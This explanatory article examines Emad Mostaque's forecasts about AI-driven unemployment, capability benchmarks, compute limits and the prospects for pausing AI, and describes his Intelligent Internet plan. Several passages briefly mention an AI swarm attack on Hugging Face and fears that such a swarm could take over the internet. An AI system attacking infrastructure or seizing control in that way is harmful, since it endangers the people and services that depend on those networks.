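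Most of the jobs lost in November did not involve working at a computer. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, while financial companies lost only 5,000. A month earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment had grown in professional and business services, which include law and accounting firms. Monthly figures fluctuate, so this is weak evidence, but it isn't what we would expect from Mostaque's account. He also told Shapira that many jobs would move to the public sector, where he thinks performance matters less. Government employment fell by 12,000 in November, though the cuts may have more to do with politics than with AI.

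This doesn't mean he has missed his target, because he expected companies to connect AI agents to their work during 2026 and to speed up in 2027, "and then you see the real jobs numbers". On that timetable, the jobs figures for late 2027 matter much more than those for 2026.

### Is it harder for graduates?

Recent U.S. college graduates have higher unemployment than the average worker, but they did before ChatGPT existed. For decades their unemployment was lower. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic. By June 2026 the gap was the widest on record. Unemployment among recent graduates has eased since then, but the share working in jobs that don't normally require a degree rose from 41.5% in the first quarter to 42.5% in the third. Some of those who found work may have settled for less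 than they wanted.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI in the summer of 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education with the same group in the previous four summers. The comparison is between summers because graduates' unemployment is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

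A household survey reaches few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. It would be much less likely to miss the doubling of the rate that Mostaque predicts.

Even if employers stopped hiring new graduates completely, unemployment wouldn't rise enough to meet his overall forecast. American universities award about two million bachelor's degrees a year, and only one more summer's graduates will enter the job market before April 2028. If all of them were unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 1.2 points, to 5.2%. To reach 6.4%, many people who already have jobs would have to lose them. That hasn't happened so far among graduates aged 25 and over, whose unemployment rate was 2.5% in October 2026, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate*, a series based on the same household survey. This group includes Mostaque's example of someone who is "not needed anymore",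 a senior associate lawyer.

### Employment in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at companies that pay their staff through ADP. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their "exposure" to AI, which is economists' term for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

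Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap. Companies mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

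This resembles what Mostaque described to Shapira. He said companies fire people when there is a shock and otherwise just stop hiring. He asked why a company would hire graduates, whom he called "annoying."

The timing fits his account less well. He also told Shapira that AI only became competent in about December 2025, but the gap was already 15% by July 2025. AI might have reduced the need for junior staff before it could do their whole job, for example by helping senior staff work faster. But if December 2025 was the turning point, the gap should have widened faster after that. It grew by about half a point a month up to July 2025 and by slightly less over the following 11 months. Only six months of the data come after December, so faster growth may still appear.

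Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If AI were making keyboard work worthless, as Mostaque expects, employment in those occupations should be falling.

French evidence points the same way. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since the end of 2022 companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer employees are also leaving their jobs, and companies that use AI intensively have about as many staff as expected from a comparison with other companies.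 Young people can therefore find it harder to get hired while the number of jobs hardly changes.

In the United States, by contrast, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports job growth in the occupations that young college graduates tend to fill, though these may not be the ones most exposed to AI.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, whereas Fairlie and Wu measure how many graduates are out of work. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and that five move from the first group to the second. Exposed jobs now employ 95 people and other jobs 105, so employment in exposed jobs is almost 10% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, though nobody is unemployed. A similar shift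 may have happened in the United States, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the companies in the ADP sample was only about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022.

The samples differ as well. ADP's customers in the study are mostly larger companies, with more exposed occupations than the country as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also included only companies that were in the data throughout the period. In France, strong legal protection makes it expensive to dismiss permanent staff, so employers have more reason to adjust by hiring less. When Mostaque made his forecast about Indian coders in 2023, he said that nobody would ever fire a developer in France.

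A high exposure score also doesn't show that AI caused a decline. It measures what a model could do, not whether a particular employer has used one. Many exposed occupations are in technology, which hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then suffered when interest rates rose. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, while other critics blamed overhiring or remote work.

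Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have answers to some of this. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs, and when they adjust for remote work and interest rates. It has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "it's not going away." But the gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

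The effects of remote work on jobs are particularly hard to separate from those of AI. Mostaque told Shapira that anyone who could work from home during the pandemic is now at risk, because they already do their whole job on a computer. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes the same connection and reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. But companies may also avoid hiring beginners into remote jobs because it is hard to train someone you never meet, which would be true even without AI.

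A better test would compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't, but early adopters may already be growing faster or be better run. The French finding about staff numbers comes from such a comparison and is the best evidence here against large job losses so far.

### What can AI do now?

AI's abilities are much closer to Mostaque's schedule than the job figures are. The most relevant measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animating a video, drawing up architectural plans or analysing data. People judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The 240 projects took the freelancers almost 29 hours each on average.

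When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but models have improved greatly since. AI was already doing much better on other tests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which AI systems did at least as well as industry professionals nearly half the time on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks.

To meet Mostaque's deadline, the score on the index would have to rise from 2.5% in October 2025 to 95% in April 2028. Because a percentage can't exceed 100, it is better to measure the rise in odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds would have to grow from about 0.026 to 19, or roughly 14-fold a year. AI has improved faster than that on software engineering tests that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also mention, where its score went from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, a rise of about 55-fold in the odds.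 But a computer can check a program more easily than a video or an architectural plan, which makes it easier to train AI to write programs.

Even a score of 95% wouldn't quite fulfil his forecast, because he said AI would do the work better than a person and the index counts work that is as good. The index also leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, although conversation and teamwork take up much of the day in many office jobs. Unlike a freelancer with a clear brief, an employee often has to find out what the boss wants, notice that it won't work and persuade somebody in another department to change it.

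Mostaque's forecast also requires a system as good as a professional at everything to cost $10 a month. He expects AI prices to keep falling quickly, but he could be right about either the ability or the price by April 2028 and wrong about the other.

### Why haven't employers caught up?

An AI that can do 40% of freelance projects would not make 40% of freelancers unemployed, because a client who can't tell which 40% are good still needs an expert to check the work. If checking takes a third as long as doing the work, and the expert has to redo the 60% that fail, the expert spends 93% as long as before. At a success rate of 95%, that falls to 38%. Large savings may therefore come late and quite suddenly. This helps Mostaque's case, since a small effect in 2026 would not rule out a big one in 2028.

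Companies also need time to change how they work. Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* found that more than two thirds of French companies with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026. Most used general tools for tasks such as administration and sales, and they had seen only limited benefits, mainly in productivity. They expect larger gains and a "moderately negative" effect on employment over the next three years. That period runs to early 2029, well past Mostaque's deadline, and he expects a more severe effect.

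Mostaque knows about this delay, and calls the solution the "Dropbox effect". Technically minded people could always store files on their own server, but most people only began storing files online when Dropbox made it easy. He expects AI agents to spread in the same way, and to help install themselves. He also said that people's jobs "won't necessarily go", because nobody likes firing people. This is sensible, but it weakens his unemployment forecast, which depends on employers firing people.

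People who run AI companies have misjudged the delay too. Fairlie and Wu note that Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, while Sam Altman has since said he expected more displacement by now than there has been. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that companies use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. His reason is that until December 2025, AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. Mostaque also says competent AI arrived that month. If they are both right, we have had only a year to see the effects.

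### When do other forecasters expect it?

Mostaque's date for keyboard jobs is early but not unusual among people who study the question. Shapira said the consensus was that AI would be able to do most economically valuable work by about 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive in 2027 if development continues on its current path. Wennerberg describes this as a system that can match an employee of an AI lab and could then be used to make itself smarter.

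Kokotajlo had already debated the timing with Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. LessWrong published the discussion in November 2023 as *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said four years (2027), Cotra said 13 (2036) and Erdil said 40 (2063).

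Since then, the evidence has shifted towards Kokotajlo's view. It would be surprising if AI matched professionals on nearly half of a varied set of tasks by 2025 and then needed another 38 years for the rest. But Erdil also argued that some obstacles go unnoticed until earlier ones are gone, and we can learn little about those from a test made up of separate tasks.

The two also disagree about what will happen first, which affects how we should read the job figures. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research, which would speed up everything else. Unemployment could then stay low until shortly before AI becomes far more capable than people, so the 4.0% would offer no reassurance about extinction. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI will spread through the whole economy first. If so, job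 losses should give years of warning.

Mostaque's view has elements of both. He thinks models as good as those of early 2026 are enough for most office work, so he doesn't think AI has to improve itself first. He also agreed with Shapira that what is happening to jobs is "an appetizer for what's coming". If the effects on jobs come later than he predicted, that counts against his economics but does little to lower his 50% chance of doom.

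### What should we look for by spring 2028?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes April's unemployment rate in early May, so the April 2028 figure should appear a couple of weeks before the thousand days run out. A rate of 6.4% or more would make Mostaque's forecast correct, but not necessarily for his reasons. Rainey credits AI investment with some of the recent growth in manufacturing jobs. If AI disappointed investors and that spending collapsed, unemployment could rise.

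The losses would support his explanation only if they fell mainly on office workers, including experienced ones, while companies went on producing as much as before. The gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measure should by then have spread to people in their thirties and forties. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds who have a job would also be useful to check because, unlike the unemployment rate, it falls when people give up looking for work, and retirement hardly affects it.

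If unemployment is still below 5% and AI can do nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, Mostaque will have been right about the technology but wrong about its effect on jobs within two years. He could reply that employers are slow to adopt it, but his deadline depends on how fast they move. If AI's score on the index has instead stalled at 50 or 60%, his forecast about keyboard work will have failed too.

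Unemployment of 5 or 6% would be the hardest result to interpret. It would fall short of his forecast, but between two and three million more people would be out of work than in November 2026, and an ordinary recession could also cause that. The unemployment rate for recent graduates would then be more informative. He expects it to be five points above the general rate, and it is now only about one point above. A gap of three or four points would be far larger than any recorded since 1990 and hard to explain by a recession alone.

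## Why does he think it is too late to pause AI?

Mostaque thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone. He would like people to stop building it, but he doesn't think they will.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Mostaque, who was then running Stability AI, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some 33,000 others. He told Shapira he thought he and Musk were the only heads of AI companies to sign. Connor Leahy, who ran a small London company called Conjecture, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

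In April 2026 he recalled signing the letter because he needed a break, as it was all "too much", and because he saw no public discussion of where AI was heading. Two months after the letter, he signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He called it "the minimum viable existential risk statement". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed it, which was easier for them than signing the letter because the statement didn't ask anyone to stop.

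No lab paused because of the letter. Musk had registered an AI company of his own, xAI, about two weeks before it appeared.

In the April interview, Shapira described a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a treaty that would give governments an off button for AI that they could press now or later. Mostaque agreed that the treaty would be valuable, but added, "I think it's probably too late, to be honest."

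That summer, on The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Keating asked him to choose between two buttons, one that would permanently pause all frontier training worldwide and one that would release every frontier model to the public. Mostaque said he would "definitely" choose the pause, but added that he didn't know how anyone could bring one about. The choice was lopsided, because the alternative would have given everyone the most powerful models at once. A permanent pause would also hurt him less than most people in the industry, because he expects open models to catch up with wherever the frontier stops, and his own company builds on open models.

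He has therefore wanted a pause since 2023, but his expectations have fallen. Whether he is right to expect so little depends partly on what it takes to build a superintelligence and partly on what governments and companies are willing to do.

### Does superintelligence need more computing power?

Most plans for a pause rely on limiting compute, because chips and data centres are expensive and harder to hide than ideas. Mostaque told Shapira that the world already has all the compute it needs to build a superintelligence, and that it is "completely stupid" to think AGI takes massive amounts. If he is right, a ban on new data centres would come too late.

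Mostaque's argument starts from image generators. Developers train a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, by adding random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains and having the model learn to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts with noise and removes it step by step. Early versions took a winding route from noise to picture that needed many small steps. Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, a method that makes the route nearly straight, so a few large steps can be enough. Mostaque thinks genius similarly finds the shortest path from a question to its answer, and that following this path takes very little energy.

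But rectified flow only reduces the compute needed to generate images once somebody has trained the model. Training still takes a lot of compute, and more of it still helps. In the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024), Stability AI's own researchers found that bigger models kept improving with no sign of levelling off.

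Shapira made a better argument by pointing out that Einstein's brain ran on 20 watts. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, growing up and becoming an expert over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, would take about 10²⁴ operations. Renting enough chips for that would cost roughly $2 million. With a learning method as efficient as a person's, thousands of companies could therefore afford to build a very capable AI, and no limit on data centres would stop them all. The brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. Nobody has found such a method, and the brain's ability to learn evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

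### Are his prices right?

Mostaque also points to falling prices. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. The table compares the prices he gave in the two conversations with what OpenAI charged when each model came out.

| Model | Mostaque's price per million tokens | OpenAI's launch price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $600 | $60 |
| GPT-4 | $100 | $30 for input, $60 for output |
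| GPT-4.5 | $180 | $75 for input, $150 for output |
| GPT-5 | $10 | $1.25 for input, $10 for output |

His GPT-3 price is ten times too high. The others are closer, and a version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents did cost $120 for output. With the GPT-3 figure corrected, the price of OpenAI's main model fell sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-5, not sixtyfold.

His main point holds despite the mistake. GPT-5 can do far more than GPT-3, so a fair comparison holds ability constant. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made such a comparison in *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024). In late 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open model with the same score on a standard test of knowledge cost six cents. The price fell a thousandfold, or tenfold a year, which is the low end of the "ten, a hundred times per year" that Mostaque gave Shapira.

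But these are the costs of running an existing model, and a pause would restrict the training of new ones. The price of GPT-3's abilities today is weak evidence of how much compute the first superintelligence will need.

Mostaque also said OpenAI had gone back to a smaller model because GPT-4.5 was too expensive to run for customers, so the market was already discouraging giant models. He thought a model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on a million chips, was a danger that "can actually be regulated", and he suggested asking investors such as SoftBank to stop funding such projects. These views are hard to reconcile with the idea that limits on compute would miss the danger. Perhaps he thinks such limits would stop a giant model with unpredictable abilities but not a swarm of small ones.

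### How quickly do small models catch up?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls almost threefold a year and tenfold in a little over two years. Progress may be faster now that AI does much of the research.

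Small models may have benefited less from algorithmic improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of these improvements help mainly at large scale, and that methods for small models had improved much more slowly than assumed.

Small models have nevertheless followed the frontier closely. Mostaque told Shapira in April that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters was as good as the best models of the previous summer, a delay of eight to ten months. In the summer he told Keating that a newer one had reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) had reported a similar delay. Scores on standard tests can overstate how good small models are, but even a two-year delay would be short compared with the time it usually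 takes to negotiate a treaty.

This gives Mostaque a good argument that a pause has to come early. If training stopped tomorrow, people could probably run something close to today's best models at home within about a year, so a pause that began after the best models had become deadly would leave everyone with deadly models. But it is too late only if the best models are already deadly. Mostaque said that "takeoff" requires only current models, combined with one another and given a lasting memory. He also told Shapira that an AI far beyond the human brain was probably five to ten years away, which would leave time to stop before then.

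Small models also catch up partly through distillation, which Mostaque discussed with Keating. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a bigger one. If nobody trained bigger models, small ones could still approach the level of the best existing models, but progress beyond that would be slower because developers would have no better model to distill.

The companies evidently don't believe they have enough compute. They use some of it to serve customers, which doesn't contradict Mostaque, but they also need it for experiments and for training better models. Ho and his colleagues attributed most of the recent improvement in language models to larger scale rather than better methods. Mostaque told Shapira, however, that chips would be scarce for a year or two and then too plentiful, and that the days of big training runs "probably have a year left". If the leading companies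 are still planning larger runs when that year ends, in about April 2027, that will be evidence against his view of compute.

### The 10²⁷ threshold

In the debate, Mostaque said the chance to pause had gone because today's frontier models are below "the 1E27 pause level that we talked about years ago". That level is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total to train a model.

It is unclear which proposal he meant. The letter he signed in 2023 contained no such number and set the limit at GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. President Biden's executive order later that year required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra rules above 10²⁵. Neither measure paused anything, and both thresholds are lower than his.

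He could well be right that frontier models are trained with fewer than 10²⁷ operations, although the companies seldom publish the figures. He told Shapira that a leading consumer model takes about 100,000 chips to train. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for this work, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. In the debate he said that thousands of chips would be enough. Five thousand H100s would perform less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, about as many as it took to train GPT-4.

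This shows only that a limit of 10²⁷ would be too high, not that limits on compute are useless. A current model uses more than 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, by his own figure of 100,000 chips, so the limit in the 2023 letter would have applied to it. Governments could also choose a lower limit, but they would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and it would eventually affect universities and small companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

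The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed such a low limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Mostaque's threshold. Members would track AI chips and check what people used them for. They would also ban research into more efficient training, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the limit meaningless. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in under seven years.

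The ban on research addresses Mostaque's technical objection, at least in principle. But it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people with a good idea don't need a large facility. The proposal also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### "No one's gonna do it"

Mostaque, who says he used to advise several governments on geopolitics, doubts that the will to pause ever existed. "The race is on," he told Shapira. "Everyone knows this is the big thing. No one's gonna do it." He thinks governments see little reason to act while AI just does people's taxes, and that once it is powerful enough to frighten them, they see it as a weapon and want to have it first.

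He also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require a supply chain, because a model is a file that anyone can copy. He believes security at the labs is so poor that "we must assume" China, Russia and North Korea already have every frontier model. He offered no evidence for this. Even if he is right, stolen copies don't prevent a pause on training better models. Training those does require a supply chain, including the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

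Yampolskiy thinks governments and companies could still stop, out of self-interest. "We either do it or we die," he said in the debate. He argues that whoever builds an uncontrollable superintelligence would lose their money, their family and their own life, and that nobody would be left to record them in history, even as a villain. He believes people could keep 90% or more of AI's benefits by building only narrow systems, such as one that just predicts the shapes of proteins.

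His argument can be put into numbers if a superintelligence that turns out well is worth 1, narrow AI alone is worth 0.9, and everyone's death is worth 0. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with probability p can then expect a value of 1 − p from building it, so they should prefer a worldwide halt if p is above 10%. At Mostaque's 50%, the halt is worth 0.9 and building is worth 0.5.

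Nobody can choose a worldwide halt alone. If a rival carries on, a country that stops is still in danger and also loses the race. Its government could therefore prefer a worldwide halt and still race, unless it could check that the rival had stopped too. This is why Scher and his colleagues devote so much of their proposal to tracking chips.

Mostaque replied that people don't share Yampolskiy's premise. He said developers persuade themselves, out of hubris, that "somehow their AI won't be the dangerous AI". In the example, a developer who puts the risk from their own system at 2% would expect 0.98 from building it, so continuing would be in their self-interest. Yampolskiy conceded something similar when he said that nobody would build it if they were certain they would die, though very few people are certain.

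Keating was more pessimistic than either guest and said global regulation had never happened. Mostaque disagreed and pointed to the rules against biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Keating compared these to laws against murder, which people still commit, and mentioned the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. His examples show that governments cheat, but an imperfect rule can still prevent a lot of harm. Such a rule would help less against a technology that could kill everyone the first time somebody broke the rule.

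### What happened in the autumn of 2026

Soon after Mostaque claimed that no one would pause AI, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

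*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." The heads of three rival companies thus endorsed going slower within hours of one another, which no one would have expected from Mostaque's remark in April.

However, none of them had proposed to stop. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended the idea in the days after President Trump attacked it. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company that is ahead may find it easier to suggest that everyone slow down, though that doesn't make the suggestion wrong.

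Governments initially reacted much as Mostaque would have predicted. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was guardrail enough, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and that Congress was too divided to act. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

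Yet by the end of the month Trump had signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies. It includes internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to make it binding. Audits alone don't slow AI development, but any agreement to slow it would need inspectors who know what is happening inside the companies.

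The United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Neither commits a government to slow AI development.

### How much time would a slowdown buy?

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed, among other measures, a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that individual states can exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its share price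 rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see a short delay as disastrous.

The delays are small, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model built by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to estimate their effect. The first two rows assume that the waiting period applies throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

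| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer, and his figures are uncertain medians from a model with many assumptions. But they support part of Mostaque's technical case, since delaying one big training run does little if research continues, though not his conclusion that limits on compute have become pointless. Lifland and his colleagues want to cap the compute that companies can use for AI research, which assumes that progress still depends on it.

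Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which Mostaque thinks nobody will do. Lifland would do it partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He favors this approach because he thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

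Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. He believes the United States can go somewhat slower without losing its lead, and he wants to protect that lead by restricting exports to China. If Mostaque is right that a superintelligence needs no more chips than China already has, export controls protect the lead less than Amodei hopes, and even a short slowdown becomes riskier.

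Mostaque and Amodei also disagree about when a pause would be useful. Mostaque wanted to stop in 2023 and thinks the moment has passed. Amodei says a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei has the better argument about research, since nobody could have studied a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face before such swarms existed. But stopping was probably easier in 2023, when less money was at stake and today's best open models did not exist.

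Mostaque told Keating that regulation probably can't keep up but that people should still try. For now, he is working on a counterweight to dangerous AI. He thinks the public may need a shock first, and recalled that many people took COVID-19 seriously only when Tom Hanks caught it. Garekar also thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. The attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's mind but did not produce a treaty. Something worse might, if people survive the first really serious accident.

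## What is Intelligent Internet building?

Mostaque's proposed counterweight is a network of free AI systems that work for citizens and governments instead of large companies. The company meant to build it, L42 Ltd, is very small. It trades as Intelligent Internet, and Mostaque registered it in London on 14 April 2024, about three weeks after he left Stability AI. CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a summary of company register data, lists one director, one owner, 15 employees and current assets of £263,331. Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a cryptocurrency review from April 2026, reports about 18 staff and says six to eight engineers in Vietnam do the core work on AI models.

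The company had disclosed no outside funding by then, and Own Your Mind says Mostaque may be paying for it himself. Its income is probably modest. CorpSignals classes L42 as a micro company, which must meet two of three conditions: turnover below £632,000, a balance sheet below £316,000 and fewer than ten employees. L42 has too many employees, so its turnover and balance sheet must both be below the limits.

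### The four-part plan

Mostaque published *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)* on 24 July 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*, and gave the technical details the same month in *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*. The plan has four parts.

Intelligent Internet's plan starts with a cryptocurrency called Foundation Coin. Mostaque wants to issue coins only for computing that benefits the public, a rule he calls Proof of Benefit. Bitcoin, by contrast, pays people to run computers that solve puzzles with no other use. Four kinds of work would earn Foundation Coins at first: answering people's requests with an open model, training such a model, cleaning up data, and coordinating AI agents. The supply would be capped at 21 million coins, the same as Bitcoin's.

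Every person would also get a free AI agent, tied to a digital wallet that only they control. The wallet depends on a secret key kept on the owner's device, so no company could freeze it. Shapira asked what happens if you drop the device down a drain, and Mostaque answered that modern keys are recoverable. In the whitepaper, someone who loses a key registers a new one. But nobody has to prove their identity to open an account, and Mostaque does not explain how the network would distinguish the owner from a thief.

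Common Ground, the third part, is a set of rules for people and agents working together. If you wanted to object to a new road, your agent would discuss the problem with you and draft a plan. It would then appoint managing agents to hand out small jobs, such as finding the traffic data or checking the planning law. The system would record each step so that others could check how the agents reached their conclusions.

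The last part is a collection of open datasets whose origins are recorded. The network would store a digital fingerprint of each dataset, and changing a single character in the data would produce a different fingerprint. A hospital could therefore check that nobody had tampered with the data behind its AI. The fingerprint can't show that the data were accurate, so Mostaque wants human reviewers to check samples and expert groups to veto datasets that break licences or privacy rules. He also allows private datasets, such as patient records, but the public would see only their fingerprints.

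### One country's coins

Mostaque calls an AI company that serves one state or country and belongs to its citizens a "state champion." The whitepaper calls these companies National Champions, and its plan starts the network with twelve.

A woman in Cork asks her agent which school grants her son can get, and the Irish champion's computers work out the answer. The champion writes a receipt with a fingerprint of the work, the type of work and a quality score. The twelve champions take turns proposing a "block", a batch of transactions that includes exactly one receipt. If champions holding two thirds of the money at stake approve it, the network creates 50 new coins. The Irish champion sells its coins to investors, as Bitcoin miners do, and spends the money on electricity and chips to answer more questions.

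Whether this would pay for itself depends on the coin's price. Mostaque expects just over 99% of the coins to be in circulation after about 12 years, with the reward halving every 210,000 blocks. On that schedule, half of the coins would be issued in about the first 21 months. If twelve champions shared them equally, each would receive roughly 490,000 coins a year over that period.

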